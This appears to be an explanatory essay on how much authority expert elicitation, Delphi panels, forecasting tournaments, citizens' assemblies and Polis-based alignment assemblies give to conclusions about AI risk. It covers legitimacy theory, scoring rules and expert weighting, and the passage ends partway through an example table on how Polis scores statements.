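# Does the process behind an AI safety conclusion give it authority? Expert panels, forecasts, citizens' assemblies and alignment assemblies

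## What authority a process can give a conclusion

Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and citizens' assemblies are organised ways of reaching a conclusion when nobody can look the answer up. All three now appear in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where there is no long record of past catastrophes to count and many disputes are about values as well as facts. Their conclusions are usually reported with their source, as the estimate "of 272 experts" or the proposal "of a citizens' assembly". Political philosophers and researchers who study expert judgement have long asked how much weight a conclusion deserves because of its source.

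Two conclusions from 2026 serve as examples. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports that a panel of 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. A catastrophe here means something on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (February 2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland asked for "a new federal office for AI and new technologies" after four days of hearings and discussion.

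Without the processes behind them, both conclusions are ordinary claims. Many bloggers have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten or more, and any member of the Swiss parliament could propose a federal office. What do the conclusions gain from the experts revising their answers after seeing one another's, or from a lottery picking the 40 residents?

### Four things a process may supply

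A process may add *accuracy*, making the conclusion more likely to be right than what people would have believed without the process. For probabilities, the usual measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A process may also add *procedural legitimacy*, the reason people have to accept a decision because of how it was made, even if they disagree with it. It may add *perceived legitimacy*, which is how fair and acceptable people say a decision is when researchers ask them. It may also lead to *uptake*, which is what companies, governments or other bodies did because of the conclusion. Uptake requires that the conclusion caused the action, which matters in the Swiss case discussed later.

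Procedural and perceived legitimacy are easy to confused because everyday speech uses one word for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the distinction to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in it. A survey can measure that belief. Most philosophers use the word for a standard that a regime can fail even when its subjects support it. Some theorists think this distinction is too sharp. David Beetham, for example, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which lies somewhere between the two. The distinction is still useful for judging panels and assemblies, because survey ratings of fairness can rise for reasons unrelated to how fair the process was.

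Accuracy and procedural legitimacy are reasons to listen to a conclusion, while perceived legitimacy and uptake describe how people respond to it. A conclusion has *warranted authority* to the extent that its process makes it more likely to be right or gives the people affected a fair reason to accept it. It has *rhetorical authority* to the extent that the process leads people to believe or comply with it without either of those grounds. Rhetorical authority doesn't require bad faith, and one process can easily produce both kinds. Suppose a reader thinks some disaster has a 2% chance, hears that a panel put it at 15%, and moves to 12%. If the record of such panels justified moving only to 5%, then three percentage points of that shift are warranted and seven are rhetorical.

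### How they come apart

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record correctly estimates that an AI model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack within the year. Her record is a good reason to believe her, but it does not entitle her to order the model's withdrawal, and the model's users never agreed to take orders from her. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that medical knowledge alone would not supply it.

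Some philosophers separate expertise from authority less sharply. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by relying on their own judgement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On that view, a sufficiently good forecaster goes some way towards having legitimate authority. Critics object that Raz confuses authority over belief with authority over conduct. Raz replied that the objection shows only that expertise is not enough for political authority, and that it may still be necessary. On either view, performing well is different from being accepted. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this distinction to AI systems themselves, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis.

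In the reverse case, a town votes to close a data centre because residents wrongly believe its cooling system is poisoning the river. The vote is fair, since everyone can speak and every vote counts the same. The losing side may still have reason to respect the result while pressing for another vote, but the result gives nobody a reason to think the river is poisoned.

An experiment shows that people can see a process as more legitimate with very little to justify it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, asked 181 online workers to vote on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then showed them the group's decisions. Some first explored a visualization of where other participants stood, with recordings of people describing their own lives. These participants trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported a better understanding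 of how they had been reached, by 0.77. But the researchers had simulated the decisions so that every participant lost every vote. Supporters of the higher wage were shown a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents a group that mostly backed it. One participant who had not seen the visualization correctly called the process rigged. The researchers had a sound reason for this design, since people scrutinize fairness most when they lose. Still, the visualization improved participants' sense of how the group had decided when there had been no group decision to understand.

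Uptake of an assembly's proposal doesn't show that the assembly influenced the government. The 40 residents who proposed a federal AI office for Switzerland met in November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*, the Swiss government had already said on 8 September 2025 that it would examine expanding a federal AI coordination office. If it set up an office in 2027, that would match the assembly's proposal, but the assembly might have had no influence on the decision.

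### Input, output and throughput

Political scientists have older terms for the grounds on which people might accept a decision. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) derives two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government by the people gives decisions *input legitimacy*, meaning they bind because they express what the members of a community want. Government for the people gives them *output legitimacy*, meaning they bind because they solve problems the members could not solve alone. The two can conflict. Unanimous consent is the best possible input, but seeking it among people who disagree may block any effective solution. Scharpf describes deliberative democracy, which holds that public reasoning should come before decisions, as a bridge between the two, since it sets rules for the input in the hope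 of getting a reasonable output.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, objected that this leaves out *throughput legitimacy*, the quality of the process that turns people's demands into policy. Her *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) sets five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. For a citizens' panel, throughput would cover such matters as who chose the speakers and whether the organisers can show how a remark on day one became a proposal on day four. Participants' opinions of the process are useful evidence, but only of perceived legitimacy. The Swiss residents rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 on a scale that went up to 11, but people who heard a subtly one-sided briefing might well rate it just as highly.

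An expert panel has almost no input legitimacy in this sense and claims none. Its case rests on output, meaning that it gets things right, with some help from a transparent method. A citizens' assembly claims input legitimacy through *sortition*, the choice of participants by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Scharpf, however, was writing about governments, which make binding decisions and can enforce them. Most panels and assemblies in AI policy bind nobody, and the EPFL AI Center presents its assembly's proposals as a "working basis" for further debate. A legitimate procedure can therefore give officials, at most, a duty to take the result seriously and give reasons if they reject it.

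### Fair, and better than a coin

Estlund argues that fairness alone is not enough to give a process authority. If democracy mattered only because it gives everyone an equal chance of affecting the outcome, a coin flip would do just as well, because everyone's chance of affecting it is equally zero. Hardly anyone would accept laws made that way, and Estlund infers that people expect a process to bring some intelligence to the question.

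Estlund's positive view, *epistemic proceduralism*, takes the jury trial as its model. A properly run trial creates duties even if the jury gets the verdict wrong. The jailer must not free a convicted prisoner, and neighbours must not punish someone whom the jury acquitted. These duties depend on trials tending to reach correct verdicts, so they would not exist if the court picked the guilty at random. Estlund thinks they bind even people who never agreed to the system, as long as refusing to agree would have been wrong.

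Two other features of Estlund's theory bear on AI panels. First, a procedure more accurate than democracy may exist, perhaps rule by the wise, but it has no authority over people who can reasonably doubt that the rulers are wise. To have authority, a procedure must be the best, or nearly the best, of those that every reasonable point of view could accept. Second, such a procedure gives people a reason to comply with the outcome. Estlund acknowledges that it gives them no strong reason to *believe* the outcome is right, and that anyone who knows the subject well, or knows whom to trust on it, may still think the majority is mistaken.

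He needs only a modest tendency towards good answers, so he doesn't have to rely on Condorcet's jury theorem. This famous eighteenth-century argument assumes that voters choose between two options, judge independently, and are each more likely right than wrong. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, large groups are almost always wrong. The theorem is fragile because real voters share sources and errors, so they don't judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) add in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that where the theorem works, a large enough group of experts can use it too, which is awkward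 for democrats.

Thomas Christiano, Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny defend fairness against the coin example. Each argues that democracy is fair in a way no lottery is, because it treats people publicly as equals or keeps some from being subordinate to others. This is a good reply for elections, but it is weaker for a citizens' assembly of 40 people, because the millions outside the room had no vote in it. Such an assembly therefore probably needs to meet Estlund's second condition more than a parliament does.

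### The processes

*Expert elicitation* is the general name for structured ways of collecting judgements, often probabilities, from specialists. Citizen processes involve members of the public instead. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* contrasts them with focus groups, which record the opinions people already have, whereas citizen processes try to find out what people would conclude if they had time and good information. *Participatory foresight* is a looser family of methods in which a group explores possible futures together.

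| Process | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Specialists, each working alone | Answer a questionnaire once | Averages and spreads of opinion, often as probabilities |
| Delphi | Specialists, anonymous to one another | Answer in several rounds, see the group's answers, and may revise their own | Revised estimates or ratings, with a measure of agreement |
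| Forecasting tournament | Specialists, the public, or superforecasters (people picked for a record of accurate forecasts, not for knowledge of the subject) | Put probabilities on events with a deadline | Forecasts, and scores once the outcomes are known |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually tens of residents, chosen by sortition | Hear evidence, deliberate for days, and vote | Recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample of the public | Fill in a survey, study a briefing, deliberate, and fill in the survey again | Opinions before and after |
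| Alignment assembly | Members of the public, often online | Suggest, discuss and vote on how AI systems should behave or who should govern them | Principles or priorities for a developer or government |
| Scenario exercise | Officials, specialists or the public | Work through imagined futures in workshops or simulation games | Storylines, and gaps in existing plans |

Alignment assemblies are the newest of these processes, and the label covers quite different things. Some use Polis, which *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes as an open-source opinion-mapping tool that finds clusters of agreement across large groups. Having thousands of people click "agree" or "disagree" on such a platform is rather different from having 40 people meet for four days, so the reputation of one method should not be used to support a result from the other.

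### What kind of conclusion it is

A *forecast* gives the probability of an event by some date. Testing forecasts means comparing many of them with what happened, because a single outcome neither confirms nor refutes a 10% estimate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

A *risk ranking* can be right even when the probabilities behind it are wrong. If every expert doubles every probability, the forecasts are badly off but the order stays the same. However, the order also depends on what the risks are ranked by. In the same study, overreliance on AI came eighth when experts named their top concerns and twentieth by expected severity, and neither list is a mistake. It is useful to check whether the order holds under other reasonable measures and with other reasonable panels.

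No future event can settle a *value judgement*, such as the judgement that a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable. Steingrüber and Baum, writing about who should choose the values that AI systems follow, argue that uncertainty about ethics leaves a gap in the justification for choosing particular values. Proof that those values were correct would be enough to justify them. Since nobody can provide it, advocates of democratic methods offer a political justification instead, which is that the people affected had a say. The test for a value judgement is therefore mostly procedural: who took part, what reasons they gave, and whether those who disagree could accept the way it was reached.

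A *policy recommendation* combines the others. Anyone who recommends a measure predicts that it will work and judges that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a process may support only the prediction or only the judgement. Saeri and colleagues call for regulation, liability rules and mandatory insurance, but they did not ask their panel which measures would be effective, so the 272 experts give that advice less authority than they give the estimates. The residents behind the Swiss proposal wanted a federal office whose strategy would respect human rights and Swiss values, and a fair process can give that wish some authority. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, several bodies now share the work. Whether one new office would do it better is a question about public administration, and being chosen by lottery does not make residents better at answering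 it.

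## The case for trusting structured expert judgement

Much of the argument about AI risk is about technical facts, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or whether its developers would notice if it behaved well only during tests. Someone who has never trained or tested such a system has little basis for answering these questions. Supporters of expert panels argue that voters may be entitled to decide how much risk is too much, but they first need to know how much risk there is.

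The people who make this case professionally don't ask anyone to trust experts just for being experts, and some are scathing about them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, complain that pundits and blue-ribbon panels expect to be believed because of their credentials, without a record of accurate predictions. They looked at 33 studies in which 322 specialists gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, and researchers later compared the ranges with the true values. Only 87 of the specialists passed a basic statistical test of whether their ranges were as reliable as they claimed.

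Putting the specialists in a room together doesn't reliably help either. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists what goes wrong in meetings: the person who talks most sways the group, much of the talk serves interests other than solving the problem, and people bend towards the majority. Defenders of structured judgement claim that organisers know these errors well enough to design procedures that prevent them. This is easier to test than the claim that experts are right, because researchers can compare the same experts with and without the structure.

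### Delphi, step by step

The best-known design, the Delphi method, came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Dalkey later thought the name misleading because the method has little in common with an oracle.

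The first feature is *anonymity*. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. This is meant to limit the influence of dominant individuals, since a professor's reputation or loud voice carries no weight in an anonymous questionnaire. Dalkey reports very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know.

The organiser then provides *controlled feedback*, usually the median answer and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. This feedback is meant to reduce what Dalkey calls noise, the part of a discussion that concerns the interests of the group or its members. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organiser also invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend it or reconsider.

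*Repeated rounds* follow, in which everyone answers again after seeing the feedback. People dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public, but Rowe and Wright (2001) point out in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that anonymous panellists can change their minds without losing face. The organiser stops when the answers settle, usually after two or three rounds.

Finally, the organiser takes a *statistical summary*, the median or mean of the last round, as the panel's answer. This is meant to reduce pressure to conform. The panel never has to agree on a text, so a dissenter can keep their estimate to the end and have it count as much as anyone else's.

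Suppose five experts put the chance of an accident at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10%. The expert at 60% explains anonymously that a recent test went badly. This convinces two of the others, and the final answers are 2%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 50%, with a median of 20%. If the outliers had only moved towards the median without crossing it, the answers would have been closer together but the median would still be 10%.

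Some Delphi studies map disagreements rather than seek agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used this variant, called Policy Delphi, to question European specialists on AI policy.

### How well Delphi has worked

Dalkey's experiments in 1968 used students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check. After one round of feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. In a smaller comparison, two groups of five alternated between discussion and questionnaires. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions, which Dalkey acknowledges could be chance.

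Dalkey also worked out part of why feedback helps. Students who stuck to their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed. The changers mostly started far from the median and moved towards it, which brought the group's mean closer to the answers of the better-informed students who hadn't moved. But students were drawn much more strongly to the median than to the truth. The answers converged faster than they improved, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. A narrow range in the last round of a Delphi is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Dalkey also warned that the systematic procedure lends results an "air of objectivity" that may be spurious.

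His RAND colleague Sackman (1974) was much harsher. *Delphi Assessment* examined about 150 Delphi studies and found that the method fell well short of the professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Organisers chose "experts" by no repeatable rule, asked vague questions and accepted snap answers to complicated ones. The agreement they reported was, in Sackman's phrase, "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Worst of all, hardly anyone had checked the forecasts against independent facts. Sackman wanted governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it, but admitted that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack".

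Sackman was right to ask for validation of Delphi, and later researchers supplied some. Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with simpler ways of combining several people's judgements. Delphi did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two.

These counts are encouraging but rather weak evidence. They show which method won but not by how much. Only five of the 12 wins were clear improvements across the rounds, and two of those five may rest on the same data. Most of the panellists were students, and most experiments used a simplified Delphi in which people saw averages but no arguments. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured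 procedures, so the benefit may come from structure in general.

Two of the experiments that Rowe and Wright describe are more useful than the totals. In one, computing staff and naval personnel estimated quantities inside and outside their own fields. Their accuracy rose over the rounds on familiar subjects and fell on unfamiliar ones, so feedback seems to help only when people already know something about the subject. In the other, which Rowe and Wright ran themselves, some panellists received averages as feedback and others received people's reasons. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less, but the changes they did make tended to be in the right direction. Dalkey had found no benefit from feeding back reasons, so this isn't settled. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts from different specialities, all of whom explain their answers, which is very different from a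 panel of hundreds that sees only medians.

### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

Delphi organisers rarely find out which panellists were accurate. Forecasting tournaments are designed to show this by scoring every participant once the outcomes are known. The most famous example is a multi-year contest about world affairs run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won it. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the project began with more than 3,000 ordinary citizens and selected a small group of superforecasters based on their results, in effect giving 98% of its participants a weight of zero.

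Tournaments commonly measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on each question. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

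Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best expected score, which is the lowest, when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, she expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, she expects 0.4. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, because she would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.4 for reporting 100%.

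The Brier score has weaknesses that matter for catastrophes. If the true chance of a disaster is 3% and a forecaster says 1%, her error adds an expected penalty of only 0.02², or 0.0004. It would take an enormous number of questions to notice that she had understated the danger threefold. Colson and Cooke also object that a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although the second result would show that the forecasts were badly off. Anyone using Brier scores therefore has to check calibration separately.

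### Why averaging helps

The Brier score also makes it possible to say exactly what a panel gains by averaging its forecasts:

squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the mean. Suppose three people forecast an event and it happens.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (0.4) |
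|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | **0.447** | **0.087** |

Subtracting 0.087 from 0.447 gives 0.36, which is the squared error of the mean forecast, (0.4 − 1)². The same relationship holds for any set of forecasts. Each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the outcome. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group removes the cross term, because the differences above and below the mean cancel out.

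So the mean never does worse than the group's members do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. This is true whatever the subject and however competent the members are. Dalkey shows similarly that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group.

The guarantee is modest, though. The third forecaster's error was 0.04, far lower than the panel's 0.36. The gain from averaging comes entirely from disagreement, so a panel whose members have read the same papers and share the same mistakes gains very little. This is a good reason to follow Rowe and Wright's advice and mix specialities. It also helps explain Dalkey's worry about convergence. If feedback draws all three forecasters to 0.4, the average individual error falls from 0.447 to 0.36, but the panel's error stays at 0.36.

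### Weighting experts by a test

Even if the third forecaster is reliably better, there is a reason to include the others, because it is hard to know in advance who she is. Reputation is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance.

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts. In his *classical model*, experts answer both the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. The truth should fall between the lowest and highest values nine times out of ten.

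Her *statistical accuracy* measures how well the true values fit these claims. With ten calibration questions, about one true value should fall outside her ranges. If three do, she may just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated expert would have three or more outside with probability 0.07. The probability drops to 0.01 for four or more and 0.002 for five or more, so bad luck becomes hard to believe. The full score also depends on how often the true values fall above and below her middle values.

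An expert could pass by giving very wide ranges, so the model has a second score, *information*, which rewards narrow ones. If the quantity is the share of a population exposed to some hazard, "between 5% and 10%" is more useful than "between 3% and 90%". The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off gets zero. Statistical accuracy scores vary between experts by factors of thousands and information scores only by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

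Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a 2012 study of the damage that ship-borne invasive species have done in the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions about quantities that official reports later revealed, such as the 2006 commercial fish catch. Their statistical accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. With equal weights, the panel scored 0.044, which would fail the usual 5% test. The classical model gave weight to only two of the specialists, and their combined estimates scored 0.928. Both methods produced similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were about a third wider.

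Good calibration questions are hard to find. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict how well someone will judge matters in their own field. Dalkey's experiments with students are therefore evidence about how groups pool what they know, but little evidence about experts.

### Does the weighting work?

Colson and Cooke's validation study compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 commissioned studies. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 32 of them on the questions used to set the weights. Testing on those same questions favours performance weighting, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weighting had the better score in 26 of the 33 studies.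 If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result that good would be 0.001.

On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations were somewhat less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. The combined score rewards both qualities, and the gain in informativeness outweighed the loss in accuracy. That should suit someone who wants a sharp estimate, but a regulator whose main fear is a value falling outside the stated range might reasonably stay with equal weights.

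Earlier checks by other researchers gave mixed results. One found performance weighting ahead in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance, and a later one found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that these checks were unfair to performance weighting because they left out one question at a time. Suppose two experts give heads a probability of 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads exactly half the time. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the missing tails only 32%. The same happens to heads when one of the heads is left out, so the check penalises the method on every toss. The reply is persuasive on that point, but Cooke invented the model and has co-written much of the work that validates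 it, so more tests by people with no stake in it would help.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) have since reported on 49 studies with 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Performance weighting did better on the held-back test in 42 of the studies. The researchers also tested whether "good" experts are merely lucky. For each panel, they shuffled the answers at random among its members 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. If differences between experts were only noise, a real panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no real differences between experts, though in most panels some experts are consistently better than others.

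### Whether the skill carries over

All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers can be checked, on subjects such as telephones, fish and football scores. The main objection to relying on structured judgement here is that skill at such questions may not carry over to the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI. Nobody has ever observed one, and the systems that might cause one may not exist yet. The method's advocates have themselves made points that support this objection. Colson and Cooke's model of a suitable question is how toxic a new substance is to humans, which researchers could measure in principle and for which they may have data from other species. They accept that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 depends on what companies, governments and criminals decide to do. Rowe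 and Wright note that experts are better at assessing how things stand than at predicting change. Cooke and colleagues allow that their results might not extend to the target questions if something about the calibration questions themselves caused the differences between experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. We therefore can't yet use their records to decide which of several conflicting estimates to believe, though the finding doesn't prove that accurate forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes.

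Defenders reply, first, that policy will follow somebody's estimate even if governments can't measure the risk, and that a panel that has dealt with the known errors is better than the hunch of whoever advises the minister. Those errors don't depend on the subject. A domineering colleague can sway a discussion of AI as easily as one about telephones, and the arithmetic of averaging holds for any event. This is a good argument for preferring a structured panel to an unstructured meeting of the same people, but it doesn't show that the panel's figure is close to the truth. If every member puts a 1% risk at around 10%, the median will be around 10% too, and more rounds won't reveal the mistake.

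Their better reply is to ask questions closer to what can be checked. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe a measurement that would settle the target question if anyone could carry it out, and then look for similar measurements that someone has made but not yet published. For AI, those might be the results of forthcoming safety tests or counts of recent security incidents. If an expert's 90% ranges keep missing the next month's test results, there is reason to discount her ranges for 2030. Accurate ranges would be weaker evidence in her favour than inaccurate ones are against her, because many steps separate a test result from a catastrophe, and many of them are political. Dalkey classed material with little or no evidence behind it separately, as speculation. He thought that most major policy decisions involve some speculation, and that it was hard to say how useful a refined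 version would be to a decision-maker.

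## The case for trusting deliberation by citizens

Even if experts agreed that a new AI model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, somebody would still have to decide whether its benefits were worth that risk. At present, that decision lies mostly with the company that built the model. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." Austin objects that a few executives and officials make such choices with no political accountability.

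*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the wording. More basically, people answering a poll may never have heard the case for the other side. Supporters of deliberation think that the view people reach after hearing the evidence and arguing about it deserves more weight than a poll result, partly because it is more likely to be right and partly because people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them.

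### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). They usually choose an assembly's members through two lotteries. First they send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households, and most people ignore them. Then they draw the members from those who accept, using a *stratified* lottery that fills quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Without quotas, a group that makes up a tenth of the population would get one seat or none in about 8% of 40-person assemblies by chance alone.

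Quotas also correct for differences in who accepts the invitation, but only on the characteristics that the organisers count. If people who worry about AI are twice as likely to accept, they will still be overrepresented in an assembly with the right mix of ages and education levels.

The members then read background material, and listen to and question specialists and campaigners. Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where a trained facilitator stops talkative members from taking over and encourages quieter ones to speak. Assembly organisers are trying to manage the dominant personalities that Delphi's designers dealt with by abolishing the meeting. Towards the end, the small groups draft proposals, the whole assembly amends them, and the members vote. Many assemblies adopt a proposal only if it gets well over half the votes.

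Chwalisz and colleagues write that assemblies can reduce polarisation, produce well-reasoned recommendations and build trust. They work with DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, but they admit that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale. Some organisers have tried to save time by giving transcripts to a language model and showing the group the model's summary as "what you said". Practitioners described a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues prefer a rough summary that a facilitator checks and the group then rewrites. Who does the writing affects an assembly's authority, because the claim that citizens wrote the recommendations is much weaker if they only approved a machine's wording.

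### What a deliberative poll adds

Participants in a deliberative poll also come from a random sample, receive a briefing and talk in small groups, but they don't draft anything together and don't have to reach agreement. They fill in the same questionnaire before and after. Organisers often also survey a comparable group who did not take part, to check whether opinions changed for other reasons, such as that week's news.

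Suppose 60 of 100 participants favour a pause in AI development before deliberating and 45 favour it afterwards. If support in the comparison group stayed near 60%, the deliberation probably explains the fall. Because the organisers have each person's answers, they may also find that 25 people turned against a pause while 10 turned in favour, and they can check whether the people who learned the most were the ones who changed their minds. An assembly's final vote wouldn't reveal these changes or their likely cause.

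The drawback is that participants can't propose an option that the questionnaire leaves out. Siu (2025), of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that AI policy is often so complex, and changes so fast, that everyday perspectives are hard to capture. Briefing people first should help, but it gives whoever writes the briefing a good deal of influence.

### How Polis looks for common ground

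Alignment assemblies often use a website instead of a meeting so that far more people can take part. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots from 2023, with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In one pilot, Americans were asked which risks of language models they most wanted measured and reduced. In another, participants were asked what principles an AI model should follow.

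Polis is the best-known tool for this kind of exercise. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to one another. According to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), the tool's creators had in mind the protests in Iran in 2009 and 2010 and Occupy Wall Street in 2011, and they published its code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes what the software does with the votes. It starts from a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Each person votes on only some of the statements, so the software fills the many empty cells with estimates. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together. To sort people into groups, it places a few centres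 on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Participants can see which group they belong to and what the other groups think. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* presents this as a way of understanding people who think differently.

To score a statement, the software estimates what share of each group agrees with it and multiplies the shares together. The estimate is slightly cautious because the software adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and agreed, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100%. The adjustment hardly matters with hundreds of votes, and the figures below leave it out.

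Suppose Polis has sorted 1,000 people into groups of 800 and 200.

| Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Product of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 100% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

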